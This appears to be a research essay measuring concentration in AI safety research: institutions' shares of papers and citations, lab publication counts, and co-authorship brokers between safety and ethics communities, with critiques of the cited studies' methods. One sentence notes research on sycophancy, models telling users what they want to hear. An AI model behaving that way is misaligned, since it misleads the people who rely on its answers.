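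Google's apparent fall from first place to seventh is probably due more to changes in the data than to changes at Google. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes a new method for matching authors to organizations, which lowered some counts, and the removal of a commercial database that had supplied about 7% of publications. The American figures show how much such changes can matter. In the 2018–2023 edition, about 13,500 articles had American authors (30% of about 45,000). The new edition has 11,829. Replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the number, because American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024.

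The same problem affects any long-run trend taken from these editions. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which covers 2017–2022, put the American share at 40%. Some of the apparent shift away from the United States, from 40% to 30% to 21%, is probably real, since Chinese output grew by 365% from 2019 to 2024 and Indian output by 1,481%, but nobody can tell how much without running the new method on the old years.

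OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind are all absent from ETO's list of the ten most prolific companies. Baidu is last on that list with 76 articles, so OpenAI and Anthropic have at most 76 each. DeepMind might also have 76 or fewer, or ETO might count its articles under Google. ETO credits most significant subsidiaries to their parents in its separate dataset on companies, but doesn't say whether its safety table does the same. Either way, all of Google's articles plus 76 for each of the three labs would come to 591, or about 1% of the total.

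Robert Bosch, the German engineering company, is on the list with 93 articles. ETO also names it among the most prolific companies in research on autonomy, which includes self-driving cars. A definition of AI safety that covers robustness and testing includes a lot of this kind of work, and universities do most of it.

### The narrow count

The labs have a much larger share in the conference tracker. Its builders ranked safety organizations in two ways, using the roughly 2,300 papers they had searched.

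The first ranking credits each paper to the organization that presumably led it. MATS, a fellowship program, comes first with 48 papers (2.1%), followed by Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, with 46 (2.0%) and Google DeepMind with 42 (1.8%). The second counts a paper for every organization with an author on it. Google DeepMind leads with 107 papers (4.7%), while OpenAI has 74 (3.2%) and Anthropic has 51 (2.2%).

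The three labs' totals add up to 232, or 10% of the papers. Correcting for the affiliations that the builders think they missed would raise the figure to about 11%. Papers written jointly by two of the labs would lower it, because the total counts them twice. If every OpenAI and Anthropic paper also had a DeepMind author, the three labs would account for only 5% of the papers, but that is very unlikely.

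The order changes mainly because lab researchers join many projects that other people lead. Google DeepMind led 42 of its 107 papers, and its staff were co-authors or mentors on the other 65. In the first ranking, a company gets credit only if its own authors lead the paper, while a fellowship program gets credit as the host organization even if it appears only in the acknowledgments. When a MATS fellow writes a paper with a mentor at DeepMind, the paper counts toward MATS in the first ranking and DeepMind in the second.

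The builders also applied a looser rule to organizations that aren't companies. They assigned Mila some papers that its members had only co-authored or mentored, but did not do the same for DeepMind or Anthropic. The top three organizations had 48, 46 and 42 papers, so this difference could change their order. DeepMind would have come first if the builders had given it seven of the 65 papers it didn't lead. MATS's lead is therefore weak evidence that it produces more safety research than DeepMind.

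The 107 papers are a full count, so they probably overstate DeepMind's share of the work. The builders didn't report a fractional count. Suppose, using invented percentages, that DeepMind staff were 70% of the authors on the papers they led and 20% on the others. DeepMind's credit would be 42 × 0.7 + 65 × 0.2, or about 42 papers, the same as in the first ranking. This suggests that DeepMind's share of the authorship may be closer to 1.8% than to 4.7%.

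Neither ranking shows which institution publishes the most safety papers overall. About 1,700 of the papers have no known connection to anything on the builders' list, so they must come largely from other universities and companies. Tsinghua or Stanford could easily have more than 48 papers. Dividing by the 600 connected papers instead of all 2,300 puts DeepMind on 18% of papers, but that is roughly its share of one community's output.

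### An earlier count of the labs' papers

For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams tried to collect all the safety papers that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. They did this for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, to help funders avoid duplicating the labs' work. They included a paper if it appeared on a company's website or had a first author from the company, and if it was relevant to building AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They found 80 papers, about 31 a year across the three labs.

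They did not count papers from anyone else, so the labs' share of all safety papers can't be calculated from the 80. For a rough comparison, the conference tracker lists 519 safety papers from 2022 to 2024. If all 80 lab papers had appeared at those conferences, they would make up about 15% of the total. Some presumably did not, which would make the labs' share smaller. The labs published two papers on unlearning, which covers methods for removing dangerous abilities from a model. One reader of the study thought people outside the labs might have published more than 90 on that topic in the same period.

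The total of 80 depends on how papers were found and counted, however. IAPS's page for the study still gives the first version's total of 61, which left out relevant papers because of code errors that Delaney and colleagues found only after publication. A reader who checked the interpretability data said it missed about half of Google DeepMind's papers in that area. Delaney replied that those papers had no suitable keyword in the title and no link from the company's website. He also accepted each company's view of what counts as a paper, so informal research updates from Anthropic could qualify when similar work from DeepMind did not.

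Delaney and colleagues left out Google Brain until it merged with DeepMind in April 2023, then counted the combined group. Papers by former Brain researchers could therefore add to DeepMind's total in the second half of the period even if their work had not changed.

The labs' papers were concentrated in a few topics. Of the 80, 31 were about making better use of human feedback in training and 19 were about interpretability, most of them from Anthropic. Delaney and colleagues found one paper on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them, and none on control or on the risks from interactions between AI systems. The labs' share of the literature therefore varies widely by topic, and a funder who wanted to know whether anyone outside the labs was working on human feedback would need a separate count.

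Including blog posts can change the order of the labs. In a review of technical safety work in 2025, Arb Research listed 21 outputs from Anthropic, 14 from Google DeepMind and 13 from OpenAI. Arb chose which outputs to list, so the exact numbers don't mean much. But Anthropic publishes many of its results only on its alignment blog, which the conference tracker doesn't cover.

### Growth outside the safety organizations

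The share of the tracker's papers connected to a known safety organization or funder fell from 56% in 2019 (5 of 9) to 16% in 2026 (150 of 954). Nine papers are too few for a useful baseline, but the 2026 share is also less than half the 34% for 2019 to 2025 combined (about 450 of roughly 1,330 papers). There were far more connected papers in 2026 than in 2019, but the number of other papers grew much faster, from 4 to 804.

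This could mean that AI safety is spreading to new people, or that the language model now labels more ordinary machine learning papers as safety, perhaps because authors have learned to mention alignment in their abstracts.

A second group has since counted safety papers with a stricter test. For *Whose Safety?*, a language model first picked out possible safety papers from ten conferences, then reread each one and scored how central safety was to it. Papers where safety was only a side note were dropped, which removed 31% of the candidates. The results for the remaining papers are very close to the tracker's:

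| Year | Tracker: safety papers | Share of accepted papers | *Whose Safety?*: safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 1,282 | 6.4% |

In *Whose Safety?*, the strict count stayed about 1.5 to 2 percentage points below the loose one. The gap would have widened if papers that mention safety only in passing had caused most of the growth.

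This is decent evidence that the growth is real, though the two projects are less independent than they look. Both used DeepSeek models, read only titles and abstracts, and sorted papers into nearly the same four classes. Both could therefore misclassify a paper that oversells its connection to safety. The least reliable label in *Whose Safety?* was its score for how central safety is to a paper. A model from another family gave the same answer 85% of the time, but much of that agreement would have happened by chance. One *Whose Safety?* author reviewed 34 of the disagreements and sided with the original model in 29.

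I would be surprised if mislabeled papers and organizations missing from the list explained most of the fall. The 150 connected papers in 2026 would make up 34% of the real safety papers only if there were about 440 real ones. More than 500 of the 954 would then have to be ordinary machine learning, on top of any errors at the earlier rate. The list of organizations could also account for some of the fall if its builders left off groups founded in the last year or two.

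Safety organizations' share of papers may also be falling because parts of safety research have become ordinary machine learning. Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) make up 72% of the safety papers in *Whose Safety?*. Chatbot developers need models that follow instructions and resist attacks, so people work on these problems without any particular concern about catastrophe. Their papers fit the corpus by topic, but many would fail the motivation test that Riedel and Deibel used for their database. Control, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk, which have fewer obvious commercial uses, account for only 28 of the 2,182 papers. Safety organizations may well write most of the papers on those subjects even as their share of the whole field falls.

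A falling share for the safety organizations also doesn't prove that the field is less concentrated. The 804 other papers from 2026 could come from hundreds of institutions or mostly from a dozen large universities, and the tracker's builders didn't count them by university. ETO's figures make a wide spread more likely, since even Carnegie Mellon is on only about 1% of its articles. But those figures cover a much broader field and stop in 2024.

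## The frontier labs' share of citations

In a comparison of eleven leading institutions, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote roughly a fifth of the papers on generative AI and received almost half the citations. Each of the three also had more citations for its safety papers than any of the six universities in the comparison. The labs' lead is probably real, but its size depends heavily on the choice of institutions and on a few highly cited papers.

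### Three kinds of citation share

A lab's *received share* is the fraction of all citations to the field's papers, from any source, that go to the lab's papers. Its *top-paper share* is its fraction of the field's most cited papers, such as the top 1%. Its *reference share* is the fraction of the references in safety papers that are to its work.

A lab's received share, top-paper share and reference share can differ widely. Suppose a lab writes 5 of a field's 100 papers, and one of them describes a popular way to train chatbots. The lab gets 500 of the field's 1,000 citations, 450 of them from engineers who build products, so its received share is 50%. If two of its papers are among the ten most cited, its top-paper share is 20%. If the 100 papers list 3,000 references, and 50 of those are to the lab's work, its reference share is under 2%.

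Two projects have published data on received share and top-paper share in AI safety. No published study appears to have measured reference share, although it would be the best guide to whose work safety researchers use. The Columbia students who assembled the 200-paper canon considered using citations but decided against it. *What holds AI safety together* explains that a citation can mean many things, and that it would be hard to find a convincing way to adjust citation counts for a paper's age in a field of fast-moving posts and preprints. Anyone measuring reference share would also have to decide how to treat references to general machine learning. A safety paper typically cites the model it tests and the software it uses, and counting those would raise the big developers' share.

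### Eleven institutions compared

The main source on the share of citations the labs receive is *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Ilan Strauss, Isobel Moure, Tim O'Reilly and Sruly Rosenblat. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and the University of Washington). A search for words such as "safety", "bias" and "evaluation" left about half of the papers. A language model then classified 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research, a broad category that includes privacy, fairness and performance benchmarks.

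Strauss and colleagues took citation counts from Google Scholar and used fractional counting for both papers and citations.

Companies wrote 383 of the 1,178 safety papers, or 33%. After the adjustment, they have 255 of 693, or 37%. The increase is a little surprising because *How much of ML research is about AI safety* reports that lab researchers in the conference tracker often co-author and mentor work that other people lead. In this dataset, though, companies kept 67% of the credit for the papers they appeared on, compared with 55% for universities. Strauss and colleagues also found surprisingly little co-authorship between the two groups.

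Google DeepMind is the only company that has published more safety papers than any university. Anthropic's safety papers have the most citations, followed by OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's, and all three companies are far ahead of the universities. Most of that lead comes from papers on alignment and on testing and evaluation. Papers on ethics and bias make up a much larger share of the universities' citations than of the companies'.

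Strauss and colleagues give exact totals for each institution only for generative AI research as a whole. Safety makes up about an eighth of the universities' papers in that field and about a sixth of the companies'.

| Institution | Papers | Share of papers | Citations | Share of citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 19.0% | 69,453 | 35.0% | 72 |
| Stanford | 828 | 16.2% | 19,701 | 9.9% | 24 |
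| OpenAI | 64 | 1.3% | 17,709 | 8.9% | 278 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 878 | 17.2% | 17,030 | 8.6% | 19 |
| University of Washington | 433 | 8.5% | 13,010 | 6.5% | 30 |
| Meta | 64 | 1.3% | 12,584 | 6.3% | 196 |
| MIT | 607 | 11.9% | 12,276 | 6.2% | 20 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 7.2% | 11,973 | 6.0% | 32 |
| Berkeley | 421 | 8.2% | 9,705 | 4.9% | 23 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 1.2% | 8,127 | 4.1% | 131 |
| New York University | 411 | 8.0% | 7,136 | 3.6% | 17 |

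The five companies have 30% of the papers and 60% of the citations. The HHI is about 0.13 for papers and 0.17 for citations, so the effective number of institutions is 7.6 for papers and 5.9 for citations. Eleven institutions with equal shares would have an HHI of 0.09.

Google DeepMind's 35% of citations contributes 0.12 of the 0.17. The effective number for the other ten institutions is 6.8 for papers and 9.2 for citations, so citations are spread more evenly among them than papers are. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic publish few papers but are cited often, so they receive about as many citations as universities that publish six to fourteen times as much.

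The labs' lead over the universities is also narrower here than for safety. Of the three labs, only Google DeepMind has more citations than every university. OpenAI is behind Stanford, and Anthropic is ahead of only New York University.

### Problems with the comparison

All these shares are percentages of the total for eleven institutions, which Strauss and colleagues chose for their significant contributions. The abstract of the 2026 journal version calls them "the most influential research institutions". If the sample had included six more universities with the same output and citations as the first six, the companies' share of citations would have dropped from 60% to 43%, and their share of safety papers from 37% to 23%. The next six universities would probably have fewer citations than the first six, but there are hundreds more after them. All eleven institutions are in the United States,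 apart from DeepMind's London offices.

The coverage is also uneven. OpenAlex, which supplied most of the records, contained no Anthropic papers at all. Strauss and colleagues therefore added papers by hand from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI, along with the records for those two companies from the 80-paper collection that Delaney and colleagues had made. This was better than leaving Anthropic at zero, but it meant different rules for different institutions. Everything that Anthropic and OpenAI published as research, including research blog posts, counted as generative AI. Papers from the other nine had to be in OpenAlex and mention a term such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer". (Electrical engineers also write about transformers, so the universities' totals may include a few papers on power equipment, which would lower their average citations.)

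This affected Meta most, because Strauss and colleagues did not collect papers from its website. Their count of 64 Meta papers in five years is implausibly low for a company with a large AI research division, and they acknowledge that the companies' impact is probably larger than they measured. Google DeepMind's numbers are too high because they include all of Google. Some of the 69,453 citations belong to researchers who never worked at DeepMind or on a frontier model.

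The dataset also lacks one of the most cited papers in the field. OpenAI's 2022 paper "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" had about 13,000 citations, but the dataset includes only an earlier version, with no citation data. Adding those citations would raise OpenAI's total to about 30,700, more than any university's, and the companies' share from 60% to 63%. The HHI would fall slightly, from 0.168 to 0.162, because the citations would go to a smaller institution and reduce Google DeepMind's share.

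Including the missing paper would change the safety results much more. The labels on the chart of safety citations in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* add up to about 29,500 for all eleven institutions, and the categories too small to label could add at most about 8,000. The missing paper has more than a third as many citations as all the safety papers in the dataset combined. Including it would also put OpenAI well ahead of Anthropic, whose papers of all kinds have only 8,127 citations. The order of the three labs means very little, since one paper can change it this much.

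Strauss and colleagues used the same dataset to estimate how likely a paper was to be in the most cited 1%, allowing for its topic. They put the probability at 2% or less for university papers and around 9% for company papers. The 9% can only apply to some topics, because the top 1% of 9,439 papers is 94 papers, and 9% of all the companies' papers would be more than twice that. Those 94 papers are divided among eight safety topics and everything else, so the estimate for any one topic could depend on two or three papers.

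### Citations per article in a broader field

ETO lists the average number of citations per article for each leading organization, using its much broader definition of AI safety. Multiplying that average by an organization's number of articles gives its approximate total citations. A separate ETO table appears to cover the most cited tenth of articles, so readers can also work out how often an organization's other articles are cited.

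| Organization | Articles, 2019–2024 | Citations per article | Total citations | Articles in the most cited tenth | Citations per article for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (probably) | 363 | 199.5 | 72,400 | 119 (33%) | 33 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 646 | 90.3 | 58,300 | 126 (20%) | 24 |
| Berkeley | 412 | 84.4 | 34,800 | 87 (21%) | 28 |
| MIT | 452 | 73.5 | 33,200 | 86 (19%) | 23 |
| Tsinghua | 588 | 56.5 | 33,200 | 145 (25%) | 22 |
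| Microsoft | 326 | 99.7 | 32,500 | 86 (26%) | 26 |
| Stanford | 445 | 71.1 | 31,600 | 93 (21%) | 25 |

Google again leads in total citations, despite having far fewer articles than Carnegie Mellon. Almost nine tenths of its citations come from 119 articles. The other 244 average 33 citations each, only a little more than the equivalent articles from Berkeley. Google therefore leads mostly because it has more highly cited articles, and those articles have more citations each.

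These data cover the whole field, so they allow a rough estimate of Google's share. Articles from the ten leading countries have about 1.2 million citations, counting international articles more than once. Google's 72,400 citations would be about 6% of that total, while its articles would be about 1% of those countries' articles. Google has about 2.2% of the most cited tenth of papers, behind Tsinghua with 2.6% and Carnegie Mellon with 2.3%.

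Other companies don't share Google's advantage. IBM averages 45 citations per article, Amazon 59, Nvidia 61 and Meta 71, all below Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and MIT. Färber and Tampakis (2023), in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications*, found a similar pattern in AI research generally. Google wrote nearly one in seven of the industry's AI papers, and removing them cut the average citations of company papers by more than half, to about 41. The median was 5. A handful of companies account for most of the industry's advantage in citations, so calling it an industry advantage is misleading.

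ETO's tables can't confirm the result for OpenAI and Anthropic, because both have too few articles (at most 76 each) to appear in them. OpenAI averaged 278 citations per article in the other dataset. At that rate, 76 articles would have about 21,000 citations, fewer than Stanford has. If the average included the missing 13,000-citation paper, the total would be about 36,000, more than Berkeley has.

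### Whose work AI papers cite

The nearest substitute for reference share comes from AI research in general. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) studied 49,811 papers from ten major AI conferences, mainly from 2018 to 2022, and sorted them by the funders named in their acknowledgments. Companies had funded about 10% of the papers and public or nonprofit bodies 51%, while the rest named no funder.

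Gnewuch and colleagues compared reference lists to see whether industry-funded papers disproportionately cite each other. The share of references that went to industry-funded papers was 2 percentage points higher in other industry-funded papers than the average across the three groups. For example, using invented percentages, if the share was 15% for industry-funded papers and 12% for each of the two other groups, the average would be 13%. Because that average includes the industry-funded papers themselves, the gap from the other two groups is 3 points.

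That preference is small. Publicly funded papers and unfunded papers each favored work from their own group more than industry-funded papers did. Gnewuch and colleagues describe industry-funded research as increasingly insular in their abstract, but in the body of the paper they call the insularity moderate, which fits the numbers better.

They also checked whether AI papers cited each group in proportion to its number of papers. By 2021, industry-funded papers were getting more than a proportional share of citations. The median industry-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for publicly funded papers and 10 for unfunded ones. Even so, the type of funding is a poor predictor of how often any single paper is cited. Gnewuch and colleagues report a correlation of 0.133 between funding and citations and say it explains 13.3% of the variation, but the explained variation is usually calculated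 by squaring the correlation, which gives under 2%.

They report that 12% of industry-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% of publicly funded papers and 2% of unfunded ones. This comparison is much weaker than it sounds, because each percentage is the group's h-index divided by its number of papers. The h-index is the largest number h for which a group has h papers with at least h citations each. It usually grows more slowly than the group, so small groups get higher percentages. The citation threshold also differs between groups. The publicly funded group had more papers above a higher threshold, with 893 papers cited at least 893 times each (the 4%), compared with 570 industry-funded papers cited at least 570 times each (the 12%).

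These findings don't transfer easily to AI safety. The data end in 2022, before most of the safety papers in the conference tracker existed. The ten conferences don't include NeurIPS, one of the largest, because it was missing from the database. And a paper written entirely by a lab's own staff may name no funder. Gnewuch and colleagues would have counted such a paper as unfunded, so they measured the effects of company funding more than the work of company researchers.

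*Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) sorts papers by where their authors work and finds that academic and industry papers each cite their own kind more than expected, especially industry papers. Academic work also makes up a smaller share of the citations in papers that need a lot of computing power than in those that need little. Nobody has checked whether safety research follows the same pattern. If it does, the labs' share of references should be highest in work on large models and lower in theory.

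### From citations to influence

The AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers* (2025), a summary of the eleven-institution study by the same authors, concludes that corporate labs now "set the agenda" for AI research. It argues that researchers cite the work they build on, and they cite the labs far more than they cite anyone else, so the labs' choice of topics shapes what everyone studies. The labs prefer to study models before release and have commercial reasons to avoid studying the harms their products cause afterward, so outsiders who follow them will neglect those harms too.

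The evidence for this last step is mixed. Strauss and colleagues searched for papers on high-risk subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, and found that they made up 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. The universities might neglect these subjects because the labs do. But Strauss and colleagues point out that outsiders can't get data on how people use AI products, which would discourage this research regardless of what the labs published. University researchers also still work on ethics and bias, which the companies have largely dropped. Showing that the labs set the agenda would require evidence over time. For example, a study could show that universities took up topics soon after a lab published on them, and at a higher rate than they took up topics from each other.

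One objection is that the labs' most popular safety papers are useful for making products. For example, anyone building a chatbot has a reason to cite OpenAI's paper on human feedback, even if they have no interest in safety. A defender of the argument could reply that such papers still give safety researchers problems to study. Anthropic researchers have studied sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, and traced it partly to training on human feedback. A method used in products can therefore influence what safety researchers study, but the OpenAI paper's 13,000 citations come from all over computing, so they are weak evidence of how strong that influence is.

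Fame may also explain part of the labs' lead. Gnewuch and colleagues mention that some researchers treat a big company's backing as a sign of good methods, and that companies recruit students and professors who already have colleagues likely to cite them. This is a good reason not to treat citations as a measure of quality, but a weaker one not to treat them as a measure of influence, because a paper can still influence people who read it for the name on it. However, many of the researchers who cite it may only have mentioned it in a list of related work.

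The labs' control of the leading models also makes their share of citations harder to interpret. Researchers who test a model usually cite the developer's report on it, just as they cite the tools they use. Gnewuch and colleagues give the example of PyTorch, a machine learning library that Meta created. Such citations show that people use something, and they can come from critics. Someone who writes twenty papers on how a lab's safety training fails will probably cite the lab at least twenty times. Labs do have power over outside researchers who depend on their models, since they can decide who gets access and on what terms. Citations are a bad measure of that power because they don't capture the studies that a lab prevented by refusing access.

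People who make an idea work also tend to get more citations than those who had it first. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that universities often establish the basic concepts that companies later refine. Their examples are transformers, neural networks and reinforcement learning, although Google researchers introduced transformers. In a footnote, the AI Disclosures Project limits its claim about the agenda to applied work and says that the study did not separate applied research from theory. This is a large concession for AI safety, where much of the debate is about which problems matter.

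A lab can also keep a high share of citations after it becomes less open, because its older papers go on collecting citations for years. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and they cite a newspaper report that the company had slowed its releases to protect its lead over competitors.

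## Concentration among individual authors

Nobody appears to have published a Gini coefficient for AI safety authors, or the share of papers written by the most prolific 1%. Juric and colleagues, for example, ranked journals but not people. The most detailed study of individuals looked at who connects AI safety with AI ethics and found that about 46 people lie on 58% of the shortest co-authorship chains between the two fields, but most of that concentration has little to do with safety or ethics.

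### Papers, citations and connections

The author with the most papers need not have the most citations or do the most to connect different groups. Betweenness centrality measures connections. For each pair of authors, find the shortest chain of co-authors that links them, and then count how many of these chains pass through the person in question. In symbols, the betweenness of author v is

B(v) = Σ σₛₜ(v) ÷ σₛₜ

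where σₛₜ is the number of equally short chains between authors s and t, σₛₜ(v) is the number of those that pass through v, and the sum covers every pair of other authors. A broker is someone with a high betweenness.

Suppose four people have written twenty papers together, another four have also written twenty together, and a ninth person has written one paper with each group. All 16 chains between the two groups pass through the ninth person, so that person's betweenness is 16. The other eight have a betweenness of zero, though each has written about ten times as many papers.

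An author with only one paper can't be a broker. Their co-authors on that paper are all directly tied to each other, so no shortest chain needs to go through that author.

In the 608 documents that Azmi and colleagues found in Scopus, different people lead in output, co-authorship and citations. Roman Yampolskiy has the most documents, with 25, followed by N. M. Aliman with 11 and L. Kester with 10. Xingyu Zhao and Xiaowei Huang, who have nine each, are the central figures in the co-authorship map. The most cited document, a 2021 article on independent audits, has 20 authors, none of whom is among the 19 people with at least four documents.

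Yampolskiy is also widely cited. Three of his works are among the 20 most cited, and their 158 citations are 4.0% of the total, close to his 4.1% share of the documents. Two of the three have no co-author, so they don't link him to other researchers.

The ten most prolific authors in this corpus appear on at most 93 documents, or 15% of the total. They hold only about 4% of the roughly 2,200 author credits, since most documents have several authors. These figures are the closest thing to a published figure for the top authors' share of AI safety research, but they come from a keyword search that misses much of the field.

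A larger corpus gives a rough lower limit for the Gini coefficient. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller built it for *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, starting with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 216 safety and ethics keywords, then had a language model discard papers mainly about something else. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions; one agreed with 109 and the other with 113. The final corpus has 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors, split about equally between safety and ethics.

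Only 4,564 of these authors (22%) have two or more papers. The other 78% have one, compared with about 61% under Lotka's law with an exponent of 2, probably because many of them had only recently joined a fast-growing field. If the papers averaged five authors each, which is a guess, the 22% would hold about half of all author credits and the Gini coefficient would be at least 0.28. This minimum assumes that all 4,564 are equally productive, so the true value would be higher. A lower bound of 0.28 isn't enough to determine whether the field is more or less unequal than statistics, where *Coauthorship and Citation Networks for Statisticians* (2014) found a Gini of 0.51, or AI-assisted mathematics, where *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* found 0.45. Anyone could calculate the exact figure from the data Roytburg and Miller have released.

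### Brokers between safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller studied how separate the AI safety and AI ethics communities are. They labeled a paper as pure safety if it matched only safety keywords, pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed if it matched both. They labeled each author the same way, based on all of that author's papers. They then linked any two authors who had written a paper together, with a shorter distance between those who had written more papers together.

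The network excludes authors with only one paper, which leaves 4,564 people: 1,233 pure safety, 1,003 pure ethics and 2,328 mixed. This exclusion removed no brokers, but it reduced the top 1% from about 207 people, based on all 20,690 authors, to about 46.

The top 1% of authors by number of co-authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains between safety and ethics authors. The top 5%, about 228 people, lie on 88.1%. (The abstract gives a similar figure for the top 5% of papers, but the detailed results are for authors.)

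A chain of seven steps passes through six people and counts toward the 58.0% if any of them is in the top 1%, so these percentages mean something different from a share of papers or citations. Because one chain can count for several people, individual authors' percentages would add up to far more than 100%, as organizations' percentages can under full counting. Long chains are also common in this network. Only 33.8% of safety–ethics pairs are within seven steps of each other, and the rest are further apart or have no chain between them.

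The number of co-authors is also an imperfect way to identify brokers. A paper with 100 authors gives each of them 99 co-authors, even if most never worked together. Roytburg and Miller describe no adjustment for this, so some of the 46 may be included because they joined very large projects.

### How much is specific to the divide

In any network where a few people have far more co-authors than everyone else, those few will lie on a large share of the shortest co-authorship chains. Roytburg and Miller used two null models to test whether 58.0% was higher than expected.

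The "label-shuffle" model keeps the network the same but randomly reassigns the authors' labels. The number of "safety" and "ethics" authors doesn't change, but the labels no longer reflect what anyone works on. Over 1,000 shuffles, 52.9% of the shortest chains between the new "safety" and "ethics" authors passed through the top 1%. This figure is presumably the average.

The "degree-preserving rewire" model keeps each author's number of co-authors but changes who those co-authors are. The usual method picks two ties at random, such as Ann with Bob and Carla with Dev, and swaps the partners, so that Ann is tied to Dev and Carla to Bob. After enough swaps, the research groups and subfields that shaped the real network disappear. In these rewired networks, the top 1% carried 38.3% of the chains.

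Of the 58.0%, about 38 points would occur just because some authors have many more co-authors than others. About 15 more come from the way real co-authorships cluster, whatever the authors work on. Only about 5 points seem specific to the divide between safety and ethics. For the top 5% of authors, the equivalent is less than 2 points out of 88.1.

The 5-point gap between 58.0% and 52.9% is unlikely to be due to chance, since fewer than 1% of the shuffles gave a result above 58.0%. It may understate the real effect, because the labels are noisy. The safety keywords include ordinary research terms such as "testing" and "validation", and in a trial they matched 41% of the papers they should not have matched. Each mislabeled author makes the real labels a little more like shuffled ones, which narrows the gap. Even so, Roytburg and Miller's "hub-and-spoke" description would fit almost any two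 groups of authors picked at random from the network.

Other parts of the study give better evidence of a divide. Roytburg and Miller found that 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five steps of each other, compared with the 21.5% they would expect if the labels were random, so the gap between the two communities is modest but larger than chance would produce. The share is 23.6% among pairs of safety researchers and only 15.0% among pairs of pure ethics authors. An ethics researcher is therefore slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety researcher than of another ethics researcher.

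### Removing the most connected authors

Roytburg and Miller also removed up to 200 of the authors with the most co-authors and recalculated the shares at several points. They did the same in both null models.

| Authors removed | Top 1%: real network | Top 1%: shuffled labels | Top 1%: rewired ties | Top 5%: real network | Top 5%: shuffled labels | Top 5%: rewired ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
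| 0 | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 50 | 13.2% | 14.1% | 3.6% | 84.9% | 82.5% | 63.4% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 150 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 64.3% | 59.8% | 28.9% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

The fall to 0.0% after 100 removals has been presented as a sign that the links between safety and ethics are extremely fragile. Some chains between the two communities must remain after the top 1% of authors are removed, because the top 5% still carry 81.8% of the chains at that point. The blogger bradleclerc's stronger claim in *Closing the Gap*, that this removal completely disconnects the two communities, therefore can't be right.

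The zero is probably just a result of how they defined the top 1%. If they had ranked the remaining authors again after each removal, the new top 1% would still have carried some of the chains. A share of exactly zero suggests that "top 1%" always meant the same 46 or so people from the original network. Once all of them are gone, they can't be on any chain, whatever the rest of the network looks like. That would also explain why both null models fall to zero. (One detail doesn't fit. Removing 50 people should already have removed all 46, yet the share at that point is 13.2%. The group may have been slightly larger than 1%.)

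The results for the top 5% are more informative. If that group was also fixed, about 28 of its original 228 members were left after 200 removals, and they carried half of the remaining chains. The next most connected people had replaced most of the original hubs. In Roytburg and Miller's figures, the top 5% lost 37 points in the real network, 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired ties. This contradicts their claim that connectivity falls much faster in the real network than in the null models.

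A better test of fragility would count how many safety–ethics pairs are still linked by at least one chain after each removal, and compare that count with the null models. The published table gives only the share of chains that remain.

Some evidence suggests that well-connected authors account for more than their share of the links between the fields. Ties between authors with different labels fell from 16.9% of all ties to 9.3% when Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 authors with the most co-authors. But prolific authors have more chances to match a keyword from the other field and so be labeled mixed. Of authors with one paper, 9% count as mixed, compared with 51% of those with two or more. Removing the best-connected authors therefore removes many mixed authors, whether or not they did much to bring the fields together.

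These results don't measure who dominates AI safety, because the 46 people come from a network that is nearly half ethics research. Some of them may have written little about safety. An author could also lie on many of the chains by being well connected within one community, without working with anyone in the other. To study dominance within safety, researchers would have to drop the ethics papers and look at the chains between safety authors.

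### Brokers within AI safety

*What holds AI safety together*, by the Columbia students who chose 200 papers to represent the field's canon, builds a network of 1,815 authors and 363 institutions from safety papers alone. More than 95% of the authors belong to a single connected group, although academic and company researchers form separate clusters within it.

The students reduced but did not eliminate the extra weight that long author lists give to large projects. If a paper has n authors, each tie between two of them gets a strength of 1/√(n − 1). An author's ties from a two-author paper have a total strength of 1 with or without the adjustment. For a fifty-author paper, the total is 7 instead of 49.

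The students' main finding about individuals is that people with several affiliations, such as a professor who moved to a lab, make up less than 10% of the authors but more than 60% of those above the 75th percentile for betweenness. Most of them changed jobs in mid-career rather than joining a company or nonprofit after graduate school. Academics are also overrepresented at the very top of the ranking, which the students attribute to a handful of "superstar" researchers. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a 2026 conference paper that seems to come from the same project, describes researchers with "hybrid credentials" who connect the academic and corporate worlds.

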